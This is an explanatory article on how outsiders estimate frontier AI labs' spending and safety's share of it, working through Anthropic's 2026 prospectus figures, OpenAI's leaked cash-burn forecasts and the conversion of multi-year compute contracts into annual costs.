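# Estimating frontier AI lab budgets, and safety's share of them, from outside

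## What an AI lab spends money on and what outsiders can see

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI. Their work costs billions of dollars a year, and most of them publish no full account of where the money goes. Journalists, investors and researchers therefore estimate the budgets from leaked presentations, contracts, company filings, pay data and chip prices. Some want to know whether the business can last, and others want to know how much is spent on making the models safe, which an ordinary income statement doesn't list separately.

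The largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres, power and cloud services that a lab uses to train, study and run its models. Research compute is the part used to develop models, including experiments, data generation and the final training run, which produces the released model. The lab uses the rest to answer users' questions, and the cost of doing so is the serving cost.

Both kinds of work can use the same machines. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). So even when a lab publishes its total compute bill, outsiders may have to guess how much went to each kind of work.

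Staff are the next expense. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Labs pay employees partly in salary and partly in shares or options. The shares and options, known as stock-based compensation, count as an expense although no cash leaves the company. Labs also pay for data, both by hiring people to write and grade examples and by licensing text from publishers. For example, News Corp has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI, according to a disclosure at the foot of Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

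Labs also spend money on selling their products, and some pay a good deal of it to partners. A business can buy Anthropic's model Claude through its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account. The customer pays the cloud company, and Anthropic receives that payment minus a fee. Such sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

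Company accounts group these costs differently. Anthropic's three main headings are cost of revenue (the cost of serving paying customers), research and development, and sales and marketing, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that all three include compute. The research and development line also includes researchers' pay, so it doesn't measure research compute alone. Cost of revenue leaves out the cost of serving people who use Claude for free, for which Tom's Hardware could only give an upper limit.

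### Four numbers for one year

Newspaper reports on AI spending switch freely between expenses, cash burn, capital expenditure and commitments. These can differ widely, as they do at an invented company called Larch. Larch takes in $40 million from customers during the year, all of it in cash. In January it buys servers for $60 million and expects them to last four years. In December it signs a contract to rent at least $400 million of computing capacity over five years, starting the following January.

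| Larch's year, in $ million | Expense | Cash paid | Capital expenditure | New purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Salaries | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares for staff | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Data, sales and partner fees | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Servers | 15 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Five-year cloud contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 120 | 150 | 60 | 400 |

Larch's expenses are $120 million. Subtracting them from revenue gives an operating loss of $80 million, which is the loss from running the business before financing items and revaluations.

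Its cash burn is the cash it uses beyond what customers pay in, before any new funding. That is 150 − 40, or $110 million. Leaving aside interest, tax and the timing of payments, the two results fit together like this:

cash burn = operating loss − depreciation − stock-based compensation + capital expenditure

110 = 80 − 15 − 15 + 60

The $60 million Larch paid for its servers is capital expenditure, because the servers last for years. Larch deducts it from profit gradually, at $15 million a year, and this yearly charge is called depreciation. A training run's amortised cost is its share of that charge. If the final training run fills the servers for three months, its amortised cost is a quarter of the year's charge, or $3.75 million.

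The purchase commitment is the largest number and the one least related to the year's spending. Spread evenly, Larch's $400 million over five years is $80 million a year, and none of it falls in the year when Larch signed. A commitment may also be weaker than a fixed minimum. Tom's Hardware found minimums, ceilings and estimates among Anthropic's contracts. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic had committed itself to roughly $895.4 billion of purchases and leases by November 2026, of which $69.8 billion was due within 12 months. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under arrangements without a fixed dollar amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

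A headline could say that Larch "spent" $60 million, $110 million, $120 million or $400 million on AI, and each figure would come from a real document. Adding any two of them would be a mistake. For example, the expenses and the cash burn both include server costs.

### Choices to make before adding anything up

The first step in estimating a lab's budget is to choose which legal entity to measure. Anthropic's registration statement covers Anthropic, PBC, but other companies own some of the chips Anthropic uses. Hindustan Times described several recent deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. Adding the purchase price of those chips to Anthropic's rent would count the same hardware twice.

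The period a figure covers matters more for AI labs than for most companies because labs change so quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Multiplying either quarter by four would give a poor estimate of the year's result. Annualised revenue has the same weakness. OpenAI's version combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, and it stood at $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times. In September, CNA (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI forecast actual revenue of $36 billion for 2026.

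A lab's reported profit or loss also depends on the accounting basis. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), Anthropic reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion, an adjusted operating profit of $4.08 billion and a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. All three figures are correct, but they count different things. The adjusted figure leaves out stock-based compensation and non-cash donations. Most of the net loss comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the notes became worth more to their holders, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss for the company. Over the same nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra, a private research firm. Operating cash flow leaves out capital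 expenditure, so it can't be used on its own to work out cash burn.

For a budget, the net loss is the least useful of these figures. A revaluation of notes buys no chips and pays no researchers.

The remaining choice is between forecasts and actual results, which people confuse with the choice between leaked and official documents. OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, as CNA reported from the same *Financial Times* story. That figure is a plan, taken from a presentation that OpenAI showed around a time when it was seeking investment. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 also leaked, but they record what had already happened, and an auditor had checked them. They show costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, which credits the journalist Ed Zitron with the reporting and the *Financial Times* with verifying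 it. Leaked audited accounts are better evidence about spending than a forecast from any source, but weaker than a public filing, where outsiders can read the notes and the company answers for errors.

### What each developer had published by December 2026

Anthropic is the only one of the five whose own accounts are in a public filing. It sent a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, on 1 June 2026. Companies may submit drafts confidentially so that SEC staff can ask questions before investors see the document. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on 26 October. That filing, Form S-1, contains the prospectus that a company must publish before selling shares to the public.

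This first public version had accounts only up to 30 June, and its table of contractual obligations was blank. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November, with accounts up to 30 September and the table filled in. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

These accounts are much better than anything outsiders had before, but no auditor has checked the nine-month figures, as Rijo noted. The SEC also does not vouch for prospectuses, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy.

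OpenAI said on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted its own S-1, and that it was announcing this because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. As of early December, the company was still preparing for a possible listing in 2027, and its S-1 was not public. Outsiders learn about OpenAI's finances from leaks, its own selective statements and the other parties to its contracts.

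Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI are part of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, whose group accounts combine a lab's costs with those of a search engine, social networks or rockets. Anthropic is therefore the one case where outsiders can check an estimate against the company's own figures. A method that works well for Anthropic may still work badly for a lab inside a conglomerate, because the conglomerate buys chips for many purposes.

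### What counts as safety spending

None of these documents settles what to count as safety. A narrow definition takes in three kinds of research:

- alignment, which tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intend and to detect when they do not
- interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer
- dangerous-capability research, which tests whether a model could help someone to build a weapon, say, or break into computer systems

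A broad definition adds the work of keeping models safe in use, which means safeguards against misuse, security against the theft of models, monitoring of what models do, and policy work with governments. Anthropic draws a similar line in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which has one chapter on solving the technical problems of AI safety and another on making safety a universal practice backed by law. This loose match suggests that outsiders aren't the only ones who make the distinction.

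Some work fits neither definition neatly. It helps to ask whether a lab that cared only about sales would pay for the work anyway.

Training a model to follow instructions is the hardest case to classify. It belongs outside both definitions because it makes the model something customers will pay for, and a lab with no interest in safety would do it anyway. This holds even though the training is alignment in the literal sense of making the model do what people want. Anthropic used a related rule when it disclosed that about 6% of its research compute in a sample week in July went to safety. Work that advanced safety and capability equally counted as capability, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

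The cost of testing how well a model can hack is easier to classify, at least in principle. It is narrow safety spending if the lab runs the test to decide whether a model is safe to release, and ordinary development if the lab runs the same test to track progress on a cybersecurity product. Outsiders can usually see that a lab ran the test, but not why.

Screening AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, is another expense. According to Soni, about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out. Running such a system is monitoring, so it belongs only under the broad definition, although developing a better way to screen agents would be narrow safety research.

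Reporters have described Anthropic's safety share differently. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described it as computing resources that went to "safety monitoring", while Soni described it as safety work within research. Under Ghaffary's wording, the money would fall entirely outside the narrow definition. Soni's reading is more likely to be right, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute as separate measurements.

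An estimator has to define safety spending before calculating its share, because the definition can change the result more than any new fact about the company. If Larch's $120 million of expenses include $4 million for narrow safety research, $8 million for safeguards, security, monitoring and policy, and $6 million for training models to follow instructions, safety's share is about 3% on the narrow definition, 10% on the broad one, and 15% if the instruction training also counts. A critic who chose a definition after seeing these figures could report 3%, and a press officer could report 15%, without either misstating any cost.

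Safety's share also depends on the total it is measured against. If $2.5 million of Larch's narrow safety spending pays for compute, and its research compute comes to $25 million, safety's share of research compute is 10%, three times its share of all spending. Anthropic's 6% is also a share of research compute, and covers a single week, so multiplying it by the company's annual expenses does not give a valid dollar figure.

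## Estimating cash burn from funding rounds and leaked investor projections

Journalists can estimate a private company's cash burn without seeing any of its bills. They need to know how much cash it held at the start of a period, how much it raised, and how much it held at the end:

burn = opening cash + money raised − closing cash

Money raised means what investors and lenders paid in during the period, minus any loans the company repaid. Cash should include short-term investments that the company can sell quickly. Otherwise, moving money from a bank account into government bonds would look like spending.

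Anthropic's prospectus contains the figures for the company's whole life. By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, and it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to a passage that thezvi quotes. Opening cash was zero, because the period starts with the company's founding in 2021:

0 + 141.1 − (112.4 + 19.3) = 9.4

So Anthropic had used about $9.4 billion in roughly five years. An estimator who forgot the short-term investments would get $28.7 billion.

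### Why Anthropic used less cash than it lost

Anthropic's operating losses from the start of 2023 to June 2026 add up to $12.3 billion, based on the yearly figures in Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. That is $2.9 billion more than the cash it had used since its founding.

In the first half of 2026, for example, Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.7 billion, but its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, a difference of $4.6 billion. About $2.3 billion of the difference was stock-based compensation and non-cash donations. Interest on the company's cash added more than $1 billion (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). The remaining $1.3 billion or less came from depreciation and the timing of payments. A customer may pay before using the service, for instance,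 and Anthropic may use a supplier's machines before paying the bill.

Legal settlements can have the same effect. Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 includes $1.5 billion for settling Bartz, a copyright case brought by authors. A company records such a cost once payment becomes likely, even if it pays later. Capital expenditure has the opposite effect, as with Larch's servers.

Cumulative burn can also fall when a lab's operations bring in cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so its cumulative burn may have been as high as $13.3 billion at the end of 2025. Dividing $9.4 billion by five therefore wouldn't give the burn for any actual year.

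Burn also understates a lab's budget, because customers pay for part of what the lab spends. A rough estimate of cash spending is burn plus revenue. Adding Anthropic's revenue from 2023 to June 2026, $21.3 billion, to its burn gives around $31 billion in cash spending since its founding. OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13.1 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), which suggests cash spending of about $21 billion. Treating OpenAI's burn as its budget would miss about 62% of that spending.

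But estimating spending by adding revenue to burn makes OpenAI and Anthropic harder to compare. According to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. An estimate of Anthropic's spending can therefore include fees kept by partners that would be missing from an estimate of OpenAI's.

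### When the money raised hasn't arrived

The cash-balance method subtracts one large number from another, so a small error in either can cause a large error in the result. A 1% error in the amount Anthropic raised changes its estimated burn by $1.4 billion, or 15%.

Outside estimates of Anthropic's total capital were off by far more than 1%. Before the public filing, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) put the total at $126.8 billion. Subtracting the $131.7 billion that Anthropic held in June gives a burn of minus $4.9 billion, which would mean the company had made money over its lifetime. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote on 1 June that institutional backers had invested more than $90 billion, which gives an even less plausible burn. Both figures may have been reasonable when published and missed only money that arrived later. But PitchBook also described the $126.8 billion as "deployed",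 when most of the money was still in Anthropic's accounts.

Counting announced investments as cash received causes the opposite error, an overestimate of burn. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. An investor may pay such sums over years, or never pay the full amount. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) cites Amazon's quarterly report of 31 July, which showed $15 billion still available on a funding facility. Treating that $15 billion as already paid would have raised the estimate of Anthropic's burn from $9.4 billion to $24.4 billion.

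OpenAI's latest round has the same problem. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reports that the company received $11 billion in November 2026 as the first instalment of a round that might reach $20 billion. Counting the full $20 billion in November would overstate spending by $9 billion.

A secondary sale can look like funding, but it brings the company no money because the investor buys shares from an existing shareholder, who keeps the proceeds. Techzine's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion with new funding round* listed an $884 million secondary transaction alongside Anthropic's early rounds, but correctly left it out of the $12.4 billion total.

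For OpenAI in 2026, the cash-balance method can only give an upper limit. The company ended 2025 with roughly $40 billion in cash and raised $122 billion in March, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reported that it held more than $100 billion at the end of September. If it raised nothing else, it burned at most $62 billion (40 + 122 − 100) in nine months. That limit is higher than the $45 billion OpenAI expected to burn in the whole year, perhaps because investors had not yet paid all of the $122 billion, or because "more than $100 billion" meant $120 billion. Outsiders can't tell without an exact balance and a list of payments received.

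### Reading a leaked presentation

Leaked presentations can fill some of these gaps, and they often cover future years too. The first thing to establish is when the company made the presentation, which may be well before a newspaper reported it. The *Financial Times* published OpenAI's forecast of $278 billion in negative free cash flow on 18 September 2026, but the presentation dated from July. (Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure, so negative free cash flow is close to cash burn.)

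The next step is to separate actual results from forecasts. Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September, a month before the public filing. Its story, carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), reported 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, an operating loss of more than $8 billion and a net loss of $42 billion. All three figures agree with the public filing. They were results for a year that had ended, so Anthropic had little reason to change them.

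The same story included $518 billion of obligations for cloud services, computing and infrastructure. In Business Standard's version, these were due "in coming years", but The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to spend the whole sum in the "coming year". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Leaked* (2026) reported that one equity analyst then asked whether anybody believed Anthropic could raise half a trillion dollars in a single year. Anthropic's November filing put the amount due within 12 months at $69.8 billion, out of a total larger than $518 billion.

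Finally, the reader can check whether the numbers add up. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, OpenAI forecast revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, spending of $856 billion on computing and infrastructure, and $262 billion of other spending:

840 − 856 − 262 = −278

The result equals the forecast free cash flow, so the reporters probably didn't copy a figure wrongly or leave out a large category of spending. The match doesn't help predict whether OpenAI will earn $840 billion.

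The period also needs checking. Tom's Hardware wrote that OpenAI would burn the $278 billion "in four years", but 2026 to 2030, inclusive, is five years. The average is therefore $55.6 billion a year, rather than the $69.5 billion that four years would give.

### How OpenAI's forecasts changed

OpenAI has revised its forecasts so often that outsiders can measure how reliable they are. The table shows cash burn in billions of dollars. Negative numbers mean OpenAI expected to bring in more cash than it used. The first three rows come from The Decoder, which took them from the technology news site The Information.

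| When OpenAI made the forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 7 | 8 | 20 | 11 | −12 | −41 | −14 |
| Autumn 2025 | 9 | 17 | 35 | 47 | 8 | −38 | 69 |
| February 2026 | 8 (result) | 25 | 57 | 85 | 51 | −39 | 179 |
| May 2026 | | | | | | | 305 |
| July 2026 | | | | | | | 278 |
| December 2026 | | 45 | 40 | | | | |

The May and July totals come from *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), and the last row comes from *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026). The yearly figures are rounded, and reports of the same forecast can differ slightly. For example, *OpenAI forecasts massive $115 billion cash burn by 2029* (Jacobs, 2025) gives $45 billion for 2028, while The Decoder gives $47 billion.

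In early 2025, OpenAI expected to bring in $14 billion more than it spent from 2026 through 2030. By May 2026, it expected to burn $305 billion over the same years.

Each forecast's error is the result minus the forecast, divided by the forecast. The Information published its December report before 2026 ended, so $45 billion stands in for that year's result.

| Year | When OpenAI made the forecast | Months before the year's end | Forecast, $bn | Result or latest estimate, $bn | Error |
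|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Autumn 2025 | about 4 | 9 | 8 | −11% |
| 2025 | Early 2025 | 9 to 12 | 7 | 8 | +14% |
| 2026 | February 2026 | about 10 | 25 | 45 | +80% |
| 2026 | Autumn 2025 | about 16 | 17 | 45 | +165% |
| 2026 | Early 2025 | 21 to 24 | 8 | 45 | +463% |

The errors grow quickly with lead time, but lead time doesn't fully explain them. OpenAI's forecasts from about ten months before the end of each year were off by 14% for 2025, which may be partly rounding, and by 80% for 2026. Two years of data from one company are too few for a dependable margin of error. But all three forecasts for 2026 were too low, so an estimator who needs a range should leave much more room above OpenAI's forecast than below it.

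Some of the error for 2026 is a matter of timing. OpenAI's projected cash burn for 2026 and 2027 combined barely changed, from $82 billion in February to $85 billion in December, although the 2027 part of the December figure is still a forecast.

Burn forecasts also look worse than the spending forecasts behind them. In February OpenAI expected revenue of $30 billion and a burn of $25 billion for 2026, so it planned to spend about $55 billion. The December figures were $35 billion and $45 billion, or about $80 billion of spending. The spending figure rose by 45% and the burn figure by 80%.

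Anthropic's forecast for the second quarter of 2026 shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The company expected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026). Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, as Hindustan Times reported, and operating profit was $974 million. Profit was 74% above forecast, but costs were within 3% of forecast. A leaked forecast of spending is more useful for estimating a budget than a leaked forecast of profit or burn.

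### The $856 billion compute forecast

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. The figure in the July presentation was $856 billion, 43% more. Stan warned that part of the increase might come from a change of definition, since the February figure covered compute and the July figure covered computing power and infrastructure.

Another February figure supports that warning. The internal documents behind The Decoder's report put the cost of training and running models at $665 billion through 2030. So OpenAI had at least two figures that month for compute, or something close to it. The increase by July is 29% if measured from $665 billion.

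Compute and burn both rose from February to July. The yearly burn forecasts from February add up to $179 billion, compared with $278 billion in July. Stan also argued that burn had moved in the opposite direction from compute, but that argument measures burn from May, when it was $305 billion, and compute from February. Stan suggested that partners were paying for much of the construction. They may well be paying for many of the buildings, but that can't explain the July totals, because the $278 billion already counts all $856 billion as OpenAI's own spending.

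### Reasons to shade a forecast

A company raising money may want its future burn to look small, so that investors believe their money will last until the business pays for itself. But it may also want to show large spending plans to justify a large round. If it forecasts low revenue, it can beat the forecast later. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $100 million above its forecast, and in December the company expected 2026 revenue to be 16% above an earlier forecast.

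The figures may also depend on the audience. *OpenAI Sees Burning Through $278 Billion by 2030* (NDTV Profit, 2026) cites a person who told Bloomberg that the July presentation was part of a computing deal, not made for investors as Tom's Hardware had presumed. A company that sells computing capacity wants a customer with big plans and enough revenue to pay for them. The investors who heard $600 billion in February may have been more worried about overspending, and Stan notes that OpenAI presented that figure as a moderation. The two numbers differ in the direction these incentives would predict, but they would also differ that way if OpenAI had decided to buy more compute in the meantime. The leaked figures don't show which explanation is right.

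Companies have less freedom to distort past results than forecasts. US law forbids them to deceive investors in private rounds as well as public offerings, and a false figure for last year's revenue is easy to prove, while a forecast can turn out badly wrong without anyone having lied.

### What unnamed sources can establish

Bloomberg's source confirmed the date and purpose of the July presentation but declined to discuss its financial figures, and OpenAI declined to comment. The figures therefore have only one source, the *Financial Times*, which saw the document. Other articles that repeat the $278 billion figure don't independently confirm it.

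There is less evidence for the $45 billion forecast. The Information attributed it to "people familiar with the company's financials", and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Such people can know what OpenAI told its investors but not what it will spend next year, and they choose which numbers to pass on.

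Reports of leaked figures often omit how they were defined. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with revenue of $10 billion and an "adjusted" operating margin of −109%. Since 109% of $10 billion is $10.9 billion, the loss must also be adjusted. It excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based compensation, according to Life.ru's *Заработали $10 млрд, потеряли почти $11 млрд*. The full loss was therefore about $13.5 billion. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026) rightly compared that figure with Anthropic's loss of $567 million, which includes stock-based compensation.

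Similar arithmetic can help when reports contradict each other. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* implies that OpenAI gave investors an annualised revenue figure of about $70 billion in September, while *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* puts that month's figure at about $50 billion. Annualised revenue of $70 billion would mean about $5.8 billion in one month, more than half of OpenAI's $10 billion revenue for the whole quarter. The $50 billion figure is much more plausible, unless the larger one included partners' sales that OpenAI leaves out of its revenue.

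## Converting multi-year cloud and chip contracts into annual compute spending

Labs buy much of their compute under contracts that last for years. A signed contract is better evidence than a forecast, and the seller is often a listed company that reports to its own investors. But the published amount usually covers the whole term. Turning it into a yearly figure takes five steps:

1. Establish whether the amount is a minimum, a ceiling or an estimate.
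2. Find the start date, the end date and the delivery schedule.
3. Note who can cancel, and when.
4. Remove capacity that appears twice, for example under both a cloud company and its chip supplier.
5. Spread the payments over the years.

The simplest way to do the last step is the straight-line method, which divides the amount by the number of years. It gives $80 million a year for Larch's five-year, $400 million contract. But sellers usually deliver capacity in stages and charge for what they have delivered. Suppose Larch's supplier installs a fifth of the machines each January. Larch then pays for one batch in the first year, two in the second and five in the last, which makes 15 yearly payments for a batch:

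first year: 400 × 1/15 = 27

fifth year: 400 × 5/15 = 133

The straight-line figure is three times too high in the first year and 40% too low in the last.

### Anthropic's largest contracts

The table shows the deals Anthropic named in its first public filing, in October 2026, as Tom's Hardware listed them. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs. The last column covers the five deals with the largest stated amounts. It uses the straight-line method for all of them except SpaceX, whose figure is twelve months at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month.

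| Supplier | Amount, $bn | Kind of amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? | $bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | 161.2 | Rent, before interest | Five-year leases | Only on default | 32.2 |
| SpaceX | 120.5 | Ceiling | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | 37.2 |
| Google | 114.5 | Minimum | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches | 15.6 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | Minimum | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches | 11.0 |
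| Microsoft | 44.9 | Minimum | November 2026 to May 2033 | On breach or non-delivery | 6.8 |
| Nscale | 44.6 | Ceiling | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery | |
| Lambda | 41.3 | Approximate total | Into 2034 | $34.9bn depends on a site lease | |
| Google and other TPU providers | 125–150 | Estimate | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Not stated | |
| AMD | Over 20 | Estimate | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaches | |

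Anthropic's contract minimums set a floor on its cloud spending, but it can always buy more. If it uses less of Google's cloud than it promised, it must pay Google the difference, and similar terms apply at Amazon, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

Anthropic would pay SpaceX at most $120.5 billion, and most of that is optional. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March 2027, it would stop paying at the end of June. Nine months at the full rate from October 2026 would cost $28 billion, less than a quarter of the maximum. The committed amount is even lower, because SpaceX did not expect to deliver the full capacity until December.

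News reports of single deals tend to get the amount right but leave out whether it is a firm commitment. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026) relayed reports that Anthropic had committed $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda. Both amounts are within 1% of figures in the filing. But the Nscale figure is a ceiling, and Nscale bills only for capacity that Anthropic has accepted. The Lambda figure matches the part of the deal that either side can cancel if Lambda doesn't secure its site in time.

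The amounts also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Microsoft commitment was $30 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. It was $31.4 billion in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026 and $44.9 billion a month later. Anthropic's total minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026.

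### Capacity that appears twice

Google designs TPUs and Broadcom supplies them, so the same chips may be reported under either company's name. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a single agreement with both companies for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom put its supply at roughly 3.5 gigawatts in a filing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. An estimator who listed separate Google and Broadcom deals would have counted the same chips twice. The 1 gigawatt that Anthropic was already due to receive through Google Cloud in 2026 is separate and should also be counted.

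Deals in which a new company buys chips and rents them to Anthropic also produce duplicate figures. One announced in October covers $63 billion of Broadcom equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. An estimator should count only the rent, not the $63 billion or Broadcom's guarantee of up to about $43 billion, which Broadcom would pay only if Anthropic failed to meet its lease obligations.

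Under another agreement, Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. Rent paid with these notes should count toward an estimate of compute spending but not toward that year's cash burn, because no cash leaves the company when the rent falls due.

It is hard to tell from outside whether some commitments overlap. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes $125.2 billion of five-year lease payments for Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners run data centres for Anthropic alone. Those payments may be part of the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, which also run for five years and exclude interest.

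### Why $103 billion a year is too high for now

Spreading the five largest deals evenly over their terms gives a total of about $103 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's own schedule is much lower, with $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in its 2 November filing due in the 12 months from 30 September 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expenses in the third quarter were about $9.8 billion, or $39 billion at an annual rate.

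The straight-line estimate exceeds the sum due by $33 billion, even though the sum due covers every contract and the estimate covers only five. Most of the difference probably comes from delivery timing. The estimate includes a full year's rent on all the Broadcom machines, but many of them arrive only in 2027. If they arrived at an even pace over the 12 months, Anthropic would pay for half a year on average, which would cut the estimate by $16 billion. The estimate also applies SpaceX's full rate to every month, including those before full delivery. Tom's Hardware acknowledged that payments would ramp up, and presented the $103 billion as an average once the capacity had arrived.

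The leases push the estimate in the other direction, because the $161.2 billion leaves out interest.

Applying the straight-line method to the whole $895.4 billion produces the opposite error. The last payments fall in 2045, so the average is about $47 billion a year, a third less than the sum due in the first 12 months. A better approach uses the dates Anthropic disclosed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), $447.5 billion falls due before the end of 2030:

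| Period | Due, $bn | Years | Average, $bn a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 69.8 | 1 | 70 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 377.7 | 3.25 | 116 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 447.9 | 15 | 30 |

The fall after 2030 shows only that Anthropic has signed fewer contracts for those years; it doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to need less compute. The $103 billion is a fair guess at annual payments for the late 2020s, but a poor one for 2027. Its accuracy is partly luck, since it omits many contracts and assumes that Anthropic keeps SpaceX's capacity.

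The year's compute expense could still be lower or higher than $69.8 billion. If that figure includes SpaceX's full charges, Anthropic could save about $9 billion by leaving the SpaceX deal at the end of June 2027. Anthropic could also spend more than it has committed, as it did in 2026, when demand exceeded its contracted capacity and it bought $5 billion of short-term compute.

Equipment purchases also complicate the comparison. Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported that the company was starting to buy chips for data centres that others operate. The full price of these chips counts towards the sum due, but the company records it as an expense gradually, through depreciation.

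### Why reported totals ranged from $450 billion to $900 billion

Between late September and mid-November 2026, readers could find at least eight different totals for Anthropic's commitments. The company signed new contracts in that time, but much of the variation comes from which contracts each total includes.

| Total, $bn | Document | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | Draft reported in September | Six partners, including ceilings and estimates |
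| About 450 | Draft reported in October | Probably only the non-cancellable part |
| Over 600 | Draft reported in October | Probably the six partners plus Nscale and Lambda |
| 542–567 | Public filing, 26 October | $417bn of agreements plus the estimate for future TPUs |
| 630 | Public filing, 26 October | Seven contracts with stated amounts |
| 782–807 | Public filing, 26 October | The same seven, plus AMD and future TPUs |
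| 895.4 | Amendment, 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases to 2045, without future TPUs |
| 900.9 | Amendment, 10 November | The same, updated |

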